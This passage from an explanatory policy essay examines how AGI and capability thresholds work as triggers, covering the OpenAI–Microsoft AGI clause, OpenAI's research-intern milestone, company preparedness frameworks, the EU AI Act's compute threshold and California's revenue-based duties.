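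The two explanations overlap, though, because an undefined trigger is itself a commercial problem. Nobody can reliably value payments that will stop when an unnamed panel applies unpublished criteria. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that a vague trigger gives both sides something to dispute and makes a contract harder to value. It doesn't show how a panel or a court would have ruled, because OpenAI never declared AGI.

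### An intern and a researcher

OpenAI began using narrower goals before the clause ended. In October 2025 Altman predicted that by September 2026 OpenAI would have an AI assistant able to do research at the level of an intern, and that a more capable AI researcher would follow by March 2028. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said they would "define what that means" for the second goal when the time came, because they couldn't satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

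On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That goal is much easier to picture than AGI, but the definition leaves out how often the system has to succeed, and METR's time horizons shrink sharply when the required success rate rises.

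The published figures mostly measure how much OpenAI's researchers use AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

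An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea presumably still adds a workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly argues that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and can't show how many researchers they could replace. Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI's records, much as they have to trust Anthropic's own models to rate how much research Claude leads.

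An outside group could check this properly by collecting fifty unpublished research problems, timing skilled people on half of them to confirm that they take days, and giving all fifty to the system. Researchers could then grade the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced each one. If the group set the pass mark beforehand, OpenAI couldn't choose a convenient one afterwards.

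The 2028 goal will be harder to judge. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, reports that Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" of systems that can work coherently for as long as a project needs. In 2025, The Decoder described the goal as a fully autonomous researcher, whereas OpenAI's September announcement describes one that works under human supervision. A system that ran experiments for months but needed a person to choose the topics would meet OpenAI's description but perhaps not The Decoder's.

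Even a clearly successful automated researcher would show less than AGI was supposed to. AI research consists largely of programming and experiments that a computer can run, so a system that automates it might be useless at teaching children or settling a family dispute. This narrowness is an advantage for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, which depends on machines' ability to improve AI. OpenAI says that it doesn't know how to make AI improve itself fully and safely, and it wants governments to require companies to disclose their progress towards that point. Mandatory disclosure would help with verification only if companies had to measure the same things in the same way.

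### Thresholds in safety policies

AI companies also use capability thresholds, each for one dangerous ability, to decide when they need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons. Another "High" level is for models that help research as much as if every OpenAI researcher in 2024 had been given an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the "Critical" level above it is that major model improvements take a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

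Outsiders could test some of these thresholds. For the weapons threshold, they could give one group of novices a model and another only a search engine, then compare how well they do on harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. The research thresholds depend on a company's internal records. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such records, but also that the company can remove the most informative evidence before the public sees it.

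Another weakness of using a safety policy as a trigger is that a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, even shortly before a new model would cross a threshold, unless a law or a contract stops it. OpenAI, by contrast, needed Microsoft's agreement to change their contract, which is why the negotiations took so long.

Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has listed. McCarthy's distinction between bounded and common-sense situations applies here. A list of biology, hacking and AI research may be complete enough for today's models, but a system that could learn any human skill could also learn harmful ones that nobody had thought to test. AGI was a poor term to use as a trigger, but it did refer to this general ability to learn. A company that relies on thresholds instead could partly make up for this gap by regularly testing how fast its models learn unfamiliar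 tasks, and adding to its list of dangers when they start learning much faster.

### Computing power and revenue as legal triggers

Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining intelligence. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add smaller models it considers just as risky.

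An outsider can estimate training computation from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. Nvidia's H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second in the 16-bit format. If 10,000 of them ran for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, at 40 per cent of their top speed, the total would be

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25

which is just about the threshold. Companies don't always publish these numbers, but a regulator can demand them and compare them with electricity bills and chip purchases. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on computing power too. Their October 2025 agreement set compute thresholds for any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before OpenAI had declared it.

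Computing power is only a rough guide to ability, however. GPT-4 probably exceeded the European threshold in 2023, but it scored poorly on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The threshold may also miss newer models. If the computation needed for a given standard halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match a 10^25 model two years later with an eighth of the computation and stay well below the threshold. Letting a finished model reason for longer can also raise its scores a great deal without adding to its training total, as it did for Astra on ARC Prize's Standard harness.

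Some American states also consider the developer's size. Illinois uses revenue as a trigger. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and it places the heaviest duties on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Revenue is the easiest of these triggers to verify, because accountants, auditors and tax authorities already check it. It is used to identify companies that can afford to write safety plans and to spare small ones the expense, not to measure what a machine can do, as the $100 billion condition in the OpenAI contract was. But it can miss a new laboratory that has billions from investors and nothing to sell. Under California's law, such a laboratory could train the most capable model in the world, use it only for its own research, and escape the heaviest duties until the year after its revenue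 passed $500 million.
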